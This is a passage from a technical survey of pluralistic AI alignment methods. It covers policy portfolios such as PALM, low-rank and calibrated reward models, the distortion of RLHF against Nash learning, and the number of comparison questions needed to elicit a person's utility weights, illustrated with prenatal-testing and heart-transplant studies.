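With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 555. The bound is about 1,100 policies for two objectives, 920,000 for three and 680 million for four. The bound is somewhat loose, since the grid has 561 points for two objectives and about 88 million for four, but each extra objective multiplies the number by several hundred.

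The guarantee is also weakened by a term that grows with R. With four objectives and no penalty, the guaranteed score is 90% of the best score minus 0.12R. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, R can be as high as 4, so the guaranteed score could be as low as 90% of the best score minus 0.48.

If each person cares about only a few of the available objectives, PALM can build a separate grid for each small group of objectives and search all the grids together. For a fixed group size, the bound then grows more slowly, as a power of the total number of objectives. For example, 19 objectives form 3,876 groups of four.

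### What the experiments found

A few policies were enough to cover the range of trade-offs when Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks, using language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For the math task (brevity and helpfulness) and HelpSteer (four qualities of a response, including coherence and safety), they fine-tuned a model for each set of weights. For the other two tasks, they mixed existing models, each trained on one objective, while generating the response.

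The table compares PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. Its last three columns show the worst shortfall across 20 to 200 test weights, as a percentage of the score of a policy optimized for those weights.

| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Policies optimized | Portfolio size | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
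| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

The bound has to allow for the worst possible set of policies and rewards, but in these tasks many different weights lead to nearly the same behaviour. In the safety task, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as the model that used only one of the rewards. PALM's third policy, with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, gave a clearly different answer.

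The 6.8% loss on HelpSteer was measured on 50 test weights, and someone with other weights could lose more. The theorem does not guarantee a loss this small. The grid of 14,911 points used steps of 20% and a cut-off of 0.09, so ρ is 0.2 and δ is 0.36. With these values, the lemma's bound on the loss is 0.4V + 0.72R, which is more than V. Kim and colleagues also tuned the search and pruning tolerances separately, without enforcing all of the theorem's conditions.

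The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because PALM optimized 11 or 12 policies to select its five for HelpSteer, while the other methods optimized only five. A fairer test replaced PALM's grid with an evenly spaced one but kept the search and pruning, with a similar amount of training. This variant's worst shortfall was 9.8%, so more than half of PALM's advantage over even spacing came from searching and pruning rather than from its grid.

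PALM did not perform best in every comparison. With two policies in the safety task, even spacing did about as well in percentage terms (5.3% against 5.4%) and better in absolute terms. With three policies on HelpSteer, random weights had a smaller worst absolute loss than PALM (0.14 against 0.17).

### From four objectives to nineteen

HelpSteer's reward model scores 19 qualities. Kim and colleagues chose four that overlapped little, built portfolios using only those, and tested them on weightings of all 19. The worst shortfall rose from 17.6% to 20.6% for portfolios of two policies, and from 14.2% to 16.7% for portfolios of three. Random portfolios fell short by as much as 67% with two policies and 53% with three.

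This suggests that many of the 19 scores rise and fall together, so a few of them can approximate the rest. However, half of the 100 test weightings put no weight on the other 15 qualities. Another 40 came from a distribution that spreads weight widely, so that the largest weight averages only about 0.19. The test is therefore weak evidence about people who care mainly about one of the omitted qualities.

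These guarantees and measurements hold only relative to the given reward functions. A portfolio can contain a nearly optimal policy for every weighting and still serve people badly if the rewards measure the wrong things or omit an objective that matters. In the rabbit example, one policy trained on a single reward answered that killing rabbits for fun is not wrong. PALM would give that policy a perfect score for anyone who puts all their weight on that reward, whatever they think of the answer.

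"Optimal" also means the best that the available training method achieves, so any planning loss comes on top.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies another approach, which is to train one model that takes the user's weights as an input. The developer no longer has to store several models, but still can't test the model at every weighting. Kim and colleagues argue that a short list of representative weights remains useful for checking such a system and for offering users presets.

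### Exact coverage

Researchers studied portfolios without loss long before PALM. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every choice of weights. It can be much smaller than the set of all policies that are optimal for some weights, because it needs only one policy when several tie.

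Optimistic linear support finds such a set without a grid. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) describes how the method checks only corner weights, where which of the policies found so far is best changes. In the example with H, M and S, these are helpfulness weights of 5/7, where H and M tie, and 1/6, where M and S tie. Between two corners, the floor is a straight line and the best possible score is a convex curve, so the gap between them is largest at one of the corners. If no new policy improves on the existing ones at any corner, the set is complete. The method can also stop early, once no new policy could raise the score at any corner by more than a chosen amount.

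A complete set of policies can be very large. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) constructs problems with n situations and only two objectives in which the number of corners on the trade-off curve grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Accepting a small loss avoids this problem when there are few objectives. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the number of policies needed to cover the range within an error of ε grows polynomially with the number of situations and with 1/ε, but exponentially with the number of objectives. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) describes the same pattern for optimization problems more generally. PALM's bound does not depend on the number of situations, but it is also exponential in the number of objectives.

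### Combining policies step by step

PALM assigns each person one policy from the portfolio, but a system that acts over many steps can sometimes do better by switching between policies. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, propose storing each policy's successor features, the discounted total it is expected to earn on each objective after taking a given action in a given situation. Given new weights, the system multiplies these totals by the weights to evaluate every stored policy immediately. At each step it takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored totals are accurate, the result is at least as good as the best single stored policy.

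They also bound the loss against the best possible policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ × distance to the nearest solved weights + e).

Here γ is the discount factor, φ is the largest length of the vector of objective scores at any step, and e is the largest error in the estimated values. The proof resembles the one for PALM's lemma. Changing the weights changes the reward at each step by at most φ times the distance between the old and new weights. With discounting, the total change is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, and the bound includes this total twice. With γ = 0.99, φ = 1, accurate estimates and solved weights 0.01 away, the loss is at most 2, compared with a largest possible total reward of about 100.

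Barreto and colleagues point out that a system can therefore guarantee good performance for all weights by covering the space of weights with small balls and solving the problem at the centre of each. But the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of objectives, which is the same difficulty PALM's grid has.

Alegre and colleagues use optimistic linear support to choose which weights to solve. If, for each weighting, at least one stored policy is within ε of the best, then switching between the stored policies loses at most ε or the distance bound, whichever is smaller. In a small test problem where a submarine trades treasure value against travel time, the system learned three policies and could reproduce every policy in the complete coverage set by switching between them. In a simulated robot arm task with four objectives, it solved the problem after learning five policies,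 while the competing methods had not solved it after learning three times as many.

### Portfolios for a different family

A family of curved utility functions with only one adjustable number can need far fewer policies than a family of weighted sums. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) builds portfolios for p-means, which combine the rewards of several people into one measure of welfare. Lower values of p give more priority to people who are doing badly. At p = 1 the measure is the ordinary average, at p = 0 it is the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the reward of the worst-off person.

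The algorithm relies on the fact that a p-mean never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's welfare at p = a is at least 90% of the best possible welfare at a higher value, p = b. Anywhere between a and b, the policy's welfare is at least as high as at a, and the best possible welfare is no higher than at b. The policy is therefore within 10% of the best throughout the interval. The algorithm finds a long interval like this, trains a new policy at its upper end, and repeats until it reaches p = 1.

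The number of policies needed is of the order of log κ / log(1/c), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest and c is the fraction of the best welfare that the portfolio must achieve. With κ = 100 and c = 0.9, about 90 policies are enough, however many people are involved. This is because each new policy is needed only after the best possible welfare has grown by a factor of at least 1/√c, and its total growth is at most a factor of κ.

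A few policies were also enough in the experiments. One experiment used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers and must decide which of them its health workers should call. Two policies achieved at least 98.2% of the best welfare at every value of p tested, compared with 94.1% for policies trained at two random values of p. Seven policies reached 100.0%, but choosing them required solving 69 optimization problems. A simpler method reached 99.0% by solving only seven. Each optimization in these tests meant picking the best policy from an existing list, so the extra searching took much less computation than it would if each one required training a language model.

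The guarantee also depends on solving each problem exactly. In a simulated taxi service, a portfolio of eight policies designed to reach 90% of the best welfare reached only 87%, while a portfolio of three reached 97%. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to randomness in the learning algorithm and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies.

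## Representing many people with a few utility functions

A portfolio has to cover every weighting its formula allows, even those nobody holds. Chajewska and colleagues instead began with real people's utility functions and looked for a few that could represent the rest. Miriam Kuppermann of UCSF/Mount Zion Medical Center had collected 70 women's utility functions for the outcomes of prenatal testing, and the researchers used the 55 with no missing values.

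### Grouping women by the cost of a wrong choice

Their model covers one disease, Down's syndrome, and two tests for it, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis. Both tests can cause a miscarriage. Each of the 22 outcomes combines attributes such as which tests the woman has, whether she miscarries, whether she later conceives again and whether the child is healthy. An additive utility function would be easier to elicit, but Kuppermann's work had shown that the values of separate attributes don't predict the value of a whole outcome. For example, most women would want to conceive again after a miscarriage, but a woman who has not miscarried may not.

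Chajewska and colleagues compared two women's utility functions by the regret that each woman would have if she followed the other's best policy. Since regret is asymmetric, they averaged the two values to get a distance. They chose this measure because the distance between the functions' 22 numbers would give a rare outcome as much influence as a common one.

In the earlier example with plans A, B and C, u1 and u3 are 2.5 apart, the average of 3 and 2. By the same calculation, u2 and u3 are 2.5 apart, and u1 and u2 are 10 apart. With an ordinary distance, u1 and u2 could be at most 5 apart, since each is 2.5 from u3. The distance used here exceeds that limit because plan C is a tolerable compromise for two people who disagree completely about A and B.

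The clustering algorithm starts with each woman in her own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between them. It then represents each cluster by the member whose best policy causes the other members the smallest total loss of utility. If u1, u2 and u3 formed one cluster, u3 would represent it, because its best plan, C, causes the other two a total loss of 6, compared with 12 for A or B.

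The researchers clustered the women separately for each of several ages because the chance of Down's syndrome rises steeply with the mother's age. Averaging over ages could have produced a policy that does well on average but serves an unusual patient badly.

At every age, four clusters were enough to reduce the loss within each cluster to zero. Only four of the 18 policies in the model were best for any of the 55 women, and the same four appeared at every age, although the number of women in each cluster changed. One policy, having no tests, suited women who were relatively untroubled by having a child with Down's syndrome. Another suited women who strongly wanted to avoid this. The other two suited women who were also very afraid of aborting a healthy fetus, including some who placed a high value on knowing early.

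Women in the same cluster sometimes had very different utility functions. A woman's utilities could be far from her representative's, making η large, even though her approximation loss was zero. In such cases, the bound of 2(η + ε) + ω far overstates the loss.

The sample was small, though. If a fifth policy were best for 2% of women, a random sample of 55 would miss it about a third of the time. The full medical model also has six diseases and four tests, so it allows many more policies.

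### Six easy questions instead of 22 hard ones

To advise a new woman, the system has to find her cluster without asking her for all 22 numbers. Chajewska and colleagues used a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about outcomes and gambles, in which each answer determines the next question.

The algorithm chooses the question that most reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed the remaining women are. Entropy is zero when they all belong to one cluster and highest when they are spread evenly across clusters. The algorithm then repeats this for each group of women who gave the same answer, and stops when all the women in a group belong to one cluster. It also avoids gambles with odds that would separate women whose values are almost equal, because someone close to the dividing line would find the question hard and might answer unreliably.

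The tree for teenagers needed at most six questions and the one for 45-year-olds at most five, whereas a full assessment would require exact odds for 22 outcomes. The first question for teenagers was about having no tests and then a child with Down's syndrome. For 45-year-olds, attitudes to abortion and miscarriage mattered more.

The researchers tested the trees on women whose data they had left out of the training set. The average utility loss fell as they added training data. It was higher for 45-year-olds than for the younger groups, probably because the serious outcomes are more likely at that age and small differences in utility can change the best policy.

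The loss also fell at first as the number of clusters rose, even beyond four, and then increased. Four clusters had already removed the approximation loss within the sample, so the later changes mostly reflect elicitation loss. Women who share a best policy may answer questions differently, so splitting them into two more uniform clusters can make each cluster easier to recognize. With too many clusters, each has only a few members, and the tree starts to overfit to them.

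The loss can be large for some women even when the average is low, so Chajewska and colleagues proposed calculating an upper bound on the loss at the end of each path through the tree. A woman's answers narrow her possible utility functions to a region. The regret of a fixed policy is a convex function on that region, so its highest value is at one of the corners. If that value is too high, the system can ask another question.

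### A few weights for each person

A clustered model treats each person as one of a few types. A low-rank reward model treats each person as a blend. Person i's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y),

where everyone shares the j base rewards φ and each person has their own weights w. This is linear utility with learned objectives, as in the model by Barreto and colleagues. "Low-rank" refers to a table of rewards with a row for each person and a column for each response, in which every row is a blend of the same few rows.

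Two systems of this kind are PReF, introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), and LoRe, introduced in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). Both assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers one response to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. This probability is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1, and 95% when d is 3.

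The systems first learn the base rewards and the weights together from many people's comparisons. This is unstable because the two sets of unknowns multiply each other and the fit has many local optima. PReF reduces this instability by starting from the main patterns in the table of answers and penalizing large weights. Fitting only a new person's weights is an ordinary statistical problem with no misleading local optima.

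Bose and colleagues tested how well LoRe predicted new people's choices between pairs of responses. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Data | New people | Answers from each | LoRe | One shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 annotators | 50 | 66.2–66.7% | 60.0–64.3% |
| PRISM conversations | 643 participants | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |

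The first row shows the most diverse of three simulated populations. These users made choices using a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, so a linear family suited them by construction. LoRe was much less accurate for real people, but still more accurate than the shared reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on simulated users who each had two traits, such as a liking for short responses. PReF scored 77% after 5 answers from a user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. They describe this score in the text as a measure of how well PReF predicts choices, but label it in their table as a win rate against the original model. A separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well. In another test with 40 answers per person, using more than six base rewards helped little.

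They also compared PReF with personal instructions that participants in the PRISM project had written for a language model. A language model judge preferred responses based on these instructions to ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. PReF reached 76.7% with five answers, so a few comparisons worked better than people's own descriptions of what they wanted.

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers. After each volunteer had made 15 comparisons, PReF produced personalized versions of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Volunteers preferred these to the originals 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This result is encouraging because PReF had learned its base rewards entirely from simulated people. But the study did not test a version tuned to the volunteers' average taste, so some of the gain may come from preferences that most of them shared.

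The advantage over a shared reward also depends on the implementation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) retested both systems using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. On the most diverse simulated users, LoRe scored 89.0% and PReF 87.7%, while a single shared reward scored 90.4%. Personal weights can therefore give worse results than a shared reward when they are badly estimated.

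Lee and colleagues attribute the earlier systems' shortcomings to estimating each person's weights in isolation and treating the estimates as certain. Their method, VRF, which scored 95.3%, represents each person by a probability distribution and matches it to patterns learned from everyone.

These tests measure how well a system predicts choices or how often it produces the preferred response, but not regret, the utility people lose through its mistakes. A model that misjudges only near-ties causes little regret, but an equally accurate model could cause much more if it makes its mistakes where they matter most.

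### Matching the share of people who prefer each answer

Fitting a low-rank model requires knowing who gave each answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) require only the share of people who prefer each response in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They look for a small set of weighted reward functions that reproduces these shares. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, the functions that rank A higher should have a total weight of 0.7. They call such a set pairwise calibrated.

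A single reward function can't represent what share of people prefer each option when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a function that ranks A higher implies that everyone does, which is off by 30 percentage points. Three equally weighted functions, two ranking A higher and one ranking B higher, imply that about 67% prefer A, which is off by only about 3 points.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed is at most proportional to 1 divided by the permitted average squared error, however many people or responses there are. Their proof uses random sampling, and a simple version goes as follows.

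1. Pick k people at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k.
2. For a pair on which a share p of the population prefers the first response, the share in the sample is p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/k. This is never more than 1/(4k).
3. The expected squared error, averaged over all pairs, is therefore at most 1/(4k) too. At least one possible sample must do as well as the expectation.

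So 25 functions can achieve a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 100 can achieve 5.

The theorem shows that a small set exists, but the system still has to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with a known list of responses and exact shares. In practice, they train reward models one at a time, each to correct the errors left by the previous ones. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward function could, and improvements tapered off at around six.

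A calibrated set might include a function that represents extreme views almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that a system can remove the worst outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. Suppose the typical error is 5 points and even the best single function disagrees with people 16% of the time. One version of the theorem then guarantees only that functions disagreeing with people more than 68% of the time hold at most half the weight.

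Calibration also does not recover the population's preferences. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a second population, where half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the second. A system given only these shares can't tell the two populations apart, so it might offer B as one of its main options to the first population, where everyone prefers another response.

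### What comparisons leave out

Developers usually train one model for everyone. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a single reward function to everyone's comparisons and then train the model to score well on it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility this can lose when people disagree.

The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model, with the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal to β times the difference in their utilities. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the response they like better. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method may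 achieve only half the best achievable average utility.

For example, let β be 5, and suppose that one person in five gets a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other response. The other four get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. When the system offers A against another response, the minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses the other response 62% of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from 50–50. A would win half its comparisons if the minority were 19.9% of the population.

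All the other pairs also split 50–50, because everyone is indifferent between the two responses in each. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell A from the rest, however many people take part. With many responses to choose from, the system will probably pick a different one. The average utility is then 0.08, compared with 0.20 for A.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

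(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when each person makes one comparison and there are many responses. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. More reliable answers make the worst case worse, because someone who always picks their favourite answers in the same way whether the preference is slight or overwhelming.

Asking each person several questions could reveal the minority, since the same people would keep choosing A. But the bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses a majority vote against every other response, as most standard methods do, including RLHF.

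Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, achieves the bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Let W be the average utility of this policy and W* that of the best permitted policy. The proof has three steps.

1. The probability of preferring a response with utility x to one with utility y exceeds one half by at most β(x/4 − cy). Here βc is how far above one half the probability rises when x is 1 and y is 0. This holds because the Bradley–Terry curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4, and flattens as the difference grows.
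2. Averaging over people and responses, the Nash policy's win rate against the best policy exceeds one half by at most β(W/4 − cW*).
3. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any permitted rival, so W/4 − cW* cannot be negative. Therefore W*/W is at most 1/(4c), which equals the bound above.

For β = 5, βc is 0.493, so c is 0.0987 and the ratio is 2.53.

RLHF has a higher distortion. If the trained model is free to give any response, the distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the bound for Nash learning. For β = 5, this square is 6.4. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. With this limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

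Gölz and colleagues show this with a population choosing among three responses. In a case like theirs, suppose β is 5 and 97% of people assign utilities of 0.2 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C. The remaining 3% assign 1 to B and 0 to the others. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 3.2%. If people compare A and B with C hundreds of times as often as with each other, RLHF gives B a higher reward than A. People asked to choose between A and B would pick A 71% of the time, but those comparisons are too rare to reverse the ranking.

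Now suppose that the original model almost never gives response C, and that the limit on training prevents this from changing. RLHF moves the model towards B, which has an average utility of 0.03, even though A has an average utility of 0.19. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the permitted policies with each other directly.

This failure depends on the developer collecting comparisons between responses that the model would rarely give. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a result by Oko and colleagues (2026) for a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards. If both responses in every comparison come from the original model, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning.

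Even the best single policy can leave some groups badly off, so Brodkey and colleagues let the policy depend on which groups a person belongs to. Their algorithm achieves the same bound relative to each group's best single policy, for all listed groups at once, even if the groups overlap. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would be impractical, since twenty groups can have more than a million combinations. The number of comparisons their algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, although it also rises as the smallest group shrinks.

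A group whose members agree can do much better than the bound. Suppose β is 5 and the best single policy for a group gives its members, on average, 0.05 less utility than their individual favourites. With enough comparisons, the group loses at most 1.53 × 0.05, or about 0.08, relative to that policy. If all members have the same favourite and the policy is allowed to give it every time, they lose nothing. Choosing groups well can therefore recover much of what comparisons leave out, as the clusters did in the prenatal study.

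Brodkey and colleagues tested their algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, divided into six overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random also did better than Nash learning, at 1.12, because Nash learning's policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups.

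## How many questions it takes to find the right utility function

The prenatal study needed at most six questions to place a woman in one of four clusters. A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of questions any method needs.

### A finite list of candidates

The answers to q yes-or-no questions can form at most 2^q different sequences. If there are more candidate utility functions than sequences, at least two candidates must lead to the same sequence, and the system can't tell them apart. Finding the right one among n candidates therefore takes at least log₂(n) questions in the worst case, which is 10 questions for 1,000 candidates and 20 for a million. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument when people may also answer that two options are too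 close to call. With three possible answers per question, the minimum for 1,000 candidates falls to 7.

The system reaches the minimum if it can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates in half, but such a question doesn't always exist. Suppose there are 1,000 holidays and 1,000 candidate utility functions, each of which gives 1 to a different holiday and 0 to all the others. Comparing two holidays tests only two candidates, so the search can take 500 questions. Questions about gambles can split the candidates in half. The system can offer a random holiday from the first 500 or a random one from the rest, and the person should choose the gamble that includes their favourite. Ten questions like this are enough. But the two gambles in the first question differ in expected utility by only 0.002, so a slight misjudgment could reverse the answer.

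A single wrong answer makes halving fail, because halving never reconsiders a candidate that it has ruled out. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority raises this to 92%, but it takes 50 questions, which is more than necessary. In information theory, an answer that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, where one bit is the information in a fully reliable yes-or-no answer. Finding one candidate in 1,000 with high reliability therefore takes at least about 19 such answers. A system can get closer to this limit by keeping a probability for every candidate and updating it after each answer. Both methods assume that errors are independent, but someone who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it all five times.

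### When only the decision matters

A system that only has to choose a plan doesn't need to know which candidate utility function is right. Telling all 55 women in the prenatal study apart would take at least six yes-or-no questions, but two could in principle identify which of the four policies is best for a woman. The actual decision trees needed more than two questions because the answers to easy questions don't match the clusters exactly.

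Equivalence-class methods group together candidate utility functions that have the same best plan. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates, and plan X is best for four of them and plan Y for the other four. One question separates the X candidates from the Y candidates, while another splits each group two and two. Both questions halve the list, but only the first determines which plan is best. An equivalence-class method therefore counts the pairs of candidates that belong to different classes. There are 16 such pairs at the start. The first question leaves none and the second leaves four, so the system asks the first.

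Decision-region methods also allow a small loss. A plan's decision region contains every candidate utility function under which the plan's regret stays within a chosen limit, and the regions of different plans can overlap. The system stops asking once a single region contains all the remaining candidates.

In the earlier example with plans A, B and C, plan C never loses more than 3, so with a loss limit of 3 the system can choose C without asking any questions. With a limit of 2, plan A is acceptable for u1 and u3, and plan B for u2 and u3, so the system only has to ask whether A is better than B. Someone with utility u3 is indifferent and might give either answer, but the system chooses an acceptable plan in both cases. With a limit of 0, the system would need two yes-or-no questions.

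The saving can be much larger when there are many options. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) studies choices among combinations of items, such as routes made of road segments. Each item has a hidden weight, and the system learns only which of two combinations has the lower total weight. With n items there may be as many as 2^n combinations, but the number of comparisons needed to find the one with the lowest total weight grows only slightly faster than n². In some of these problems, comparisons can never reveal the weights themselves, because a tiny change in one item's weight may not change any answer. Even when few comparisons are needed, working out which ones to request and what follows from them can still take exponential time.

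Zilberstein and colleagues point out that answers that lead to low regret over one set of available policies may not do so over another. They therefore try to learn the weights, which a hospital system could reuse when donor supply or clinical practice changes.

### Finding the weights of a linear utility

With two objectives, the system has to find only one number, the weight w on helpfulness, because the weight on harmlessness is 1 − w. Someone who would give up one point of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness has a w above 0.5. If they would also give up three points of harmlessness for one of helpfulness, their w is above 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so six answers are enough to find w to within 0.01.

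With d objectives there are d − 1 free weights, and Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). The term ε is the largest permitted error in the utility of any outcome profile, a list of scores on the objectives scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The proof fills the space of weights with points so far apart that no estimate can be within ε of two of them. At least a constant multiple of (1/ε)^(d−1) such points fit, and each needs its own sequence of answers. For six objectives and an ε of 0.05, (1/ε)^5 is 3.2 million, and telling that many points apart takes 14 questions with three possible answers each, though the constant would change this number somewhat.

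Precision is therefore cheap when people answer reliably. Halving ε adds roughly one question per objective.

**Attribute-wise search.** *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes a method that comes close to the lower bound by running a separate binary search along each of the d − 1 dimensions. The searches narrow the true weights down to a small cube with sides of 2ε/√(d − 1), so the cube's centre is within ε of them. This takes on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions. With six objectives and an ε of 0.05, each of the five dimensions needs five halvings, for a total of about 25 questions. The method must be able to use made-up outcomes with any combination of scores, and these may look artificial to the person comparing them.

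A cutting-plane method keeps track of the region of weights consistent with the answers so far. Zilberstein and colleagues use a version that works from the region's analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. It finds a direction in which the region is wide and builds two profiles that differ in that direction but would be equally good if the central weights were correct. The answer to a comparison of the two then cuts the region through its centre. Once no two remaining sets of weights are more than ε apart, any of them is accurate enough. However, there is no advance guarantee of how many questions this will take, and the method can stall when ε is very small.

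**Iterative sieving.** Cohen-Addad and colleagues' algorithm searches a finite list of options for the best one. Zilberstein and colleagues adapt it to find a person's weights. If all profiles have length 1, the person's favourite profile points in the same direction as their weights, so finding that profile also finds the weights. Each round has three steps.

1. The system picks a small random sample of profiles from the list.
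2. The person sorts the sample by answering comparisons.
3. The system discards every profile that the sorted order proves to be no better than the sample's favourite.

The third step works because, when preferences are linear, one preference can imply others. If someone prefers scores of (5, 3) to (4, 5), they would give up 2 points on the second objective to gain 1 on the first. They must then also prefer (9, 1) to (7, 5), because that choice doubles both the gain and the loss.

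Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that each round removes at least half of the list on average. The list has N profiles, and each enters the sample with probability 2k/N, where k is the largest number of profiles that can be sorted so that no comparison with the first one follows from the others. With the list ordered from best to worst, a profile is undecided if the sampled profiles above it don't settle how it compares with the favourite. Each undecided profile that enters the sample adds a new independent comparison, and there can be at most k of these. Since each undecided profile had a 2k/N chance of entering, their average number is at most k ÷ (2k/N) = N/2.

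For linear utilities, k is on the order of d log(1/ε), so the expected number of questions is at most on the order of d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)). With six objectives and an ε of 0.05, this upper bound is about 930 questions, ignoring constant factors, compared with 18 for the lower bound.

Zilberstein and colleagues combine cutting planes and sieving in a hybrid algorithm. It starts with a fixed number of cutting-plane questions and stops there if the region of possible weights is small enough. Otherwise it moves on to sieving. Before sieving starts, and again in each round, it discards every profile that could not beat the current favourite under any of the remaining weights. The true weights always stay in the region, so this test never removes a profile that is better than the favourite. The hybrid therefore keeps sieving's guarantee on accuracy, and its bound on the number of questions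 is sieving's bound plus the number of cutting-plane questions.

### Six objectives, with and without noise

Zilberstein and colleagues compared these methods on simulated people with six objectives, using the same 20 random sets of weights for each method and level of precision. Each method could ask at most 250 questions. In the noisy test, ε was 0.05 and the simulated person misjudged the difference between two options by a random amount of up to 0.1.

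| Method | Guaranteed limit on questions | Questions without noise | Error in the weights with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-wise search | order d log(d/ε) | nearly the same as the hybrid | largest of the methods |
| Cutting planes | none in advance | up to about 50 | below 0.35 |
| Sieving | order d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) | over 100 for small ε | not singled out |
| Hybrid | as for sieving, plus the first phase | fewer than cutting planes or sieving | below 0.35, and 30% less than attribute-wise search |

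Asking random questions did not reach the target within 250 questions. The hybrid also needed fewer questions than a method based on minimax regret. In the researchers' heart transplant study, people needed about 40 questions on average. Attribute-wise search, which is simpler, does just as well as the hybrid when every answer is correct, so the hybrid's only advantage over it is that it copes better with noisy answers.

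An error of 0.35 is seven times the target of 0.05, but the resulting loss depends on which policies are available. If every profile of length 1 is available, someone whose weights are a distance r from the estimate loses r²/2 out of a best possible score of 1. The loss is then about 0.001 for an error of 0.05 and about 0.06 for an error of 0.35. If only a few policies are available, a small error can lead to the choice of a very different policy. The loss can then be as high as r times the distance between the two policies' profiles, which for an error of 0.35 could be almost 0.5.

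The guarantees for sieving and the hybrid assume correct answers. Sieving can amplify errors because it combines many answers into one inference. If it adds up comparisons with a total weight of 5 and each could be off by 0.02, the conclusion could be off by 0.1. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest allowing only inferences whose total weight stays below some limit. This limits the error, but it may remove fewer profiles per round, so the original bound on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed.

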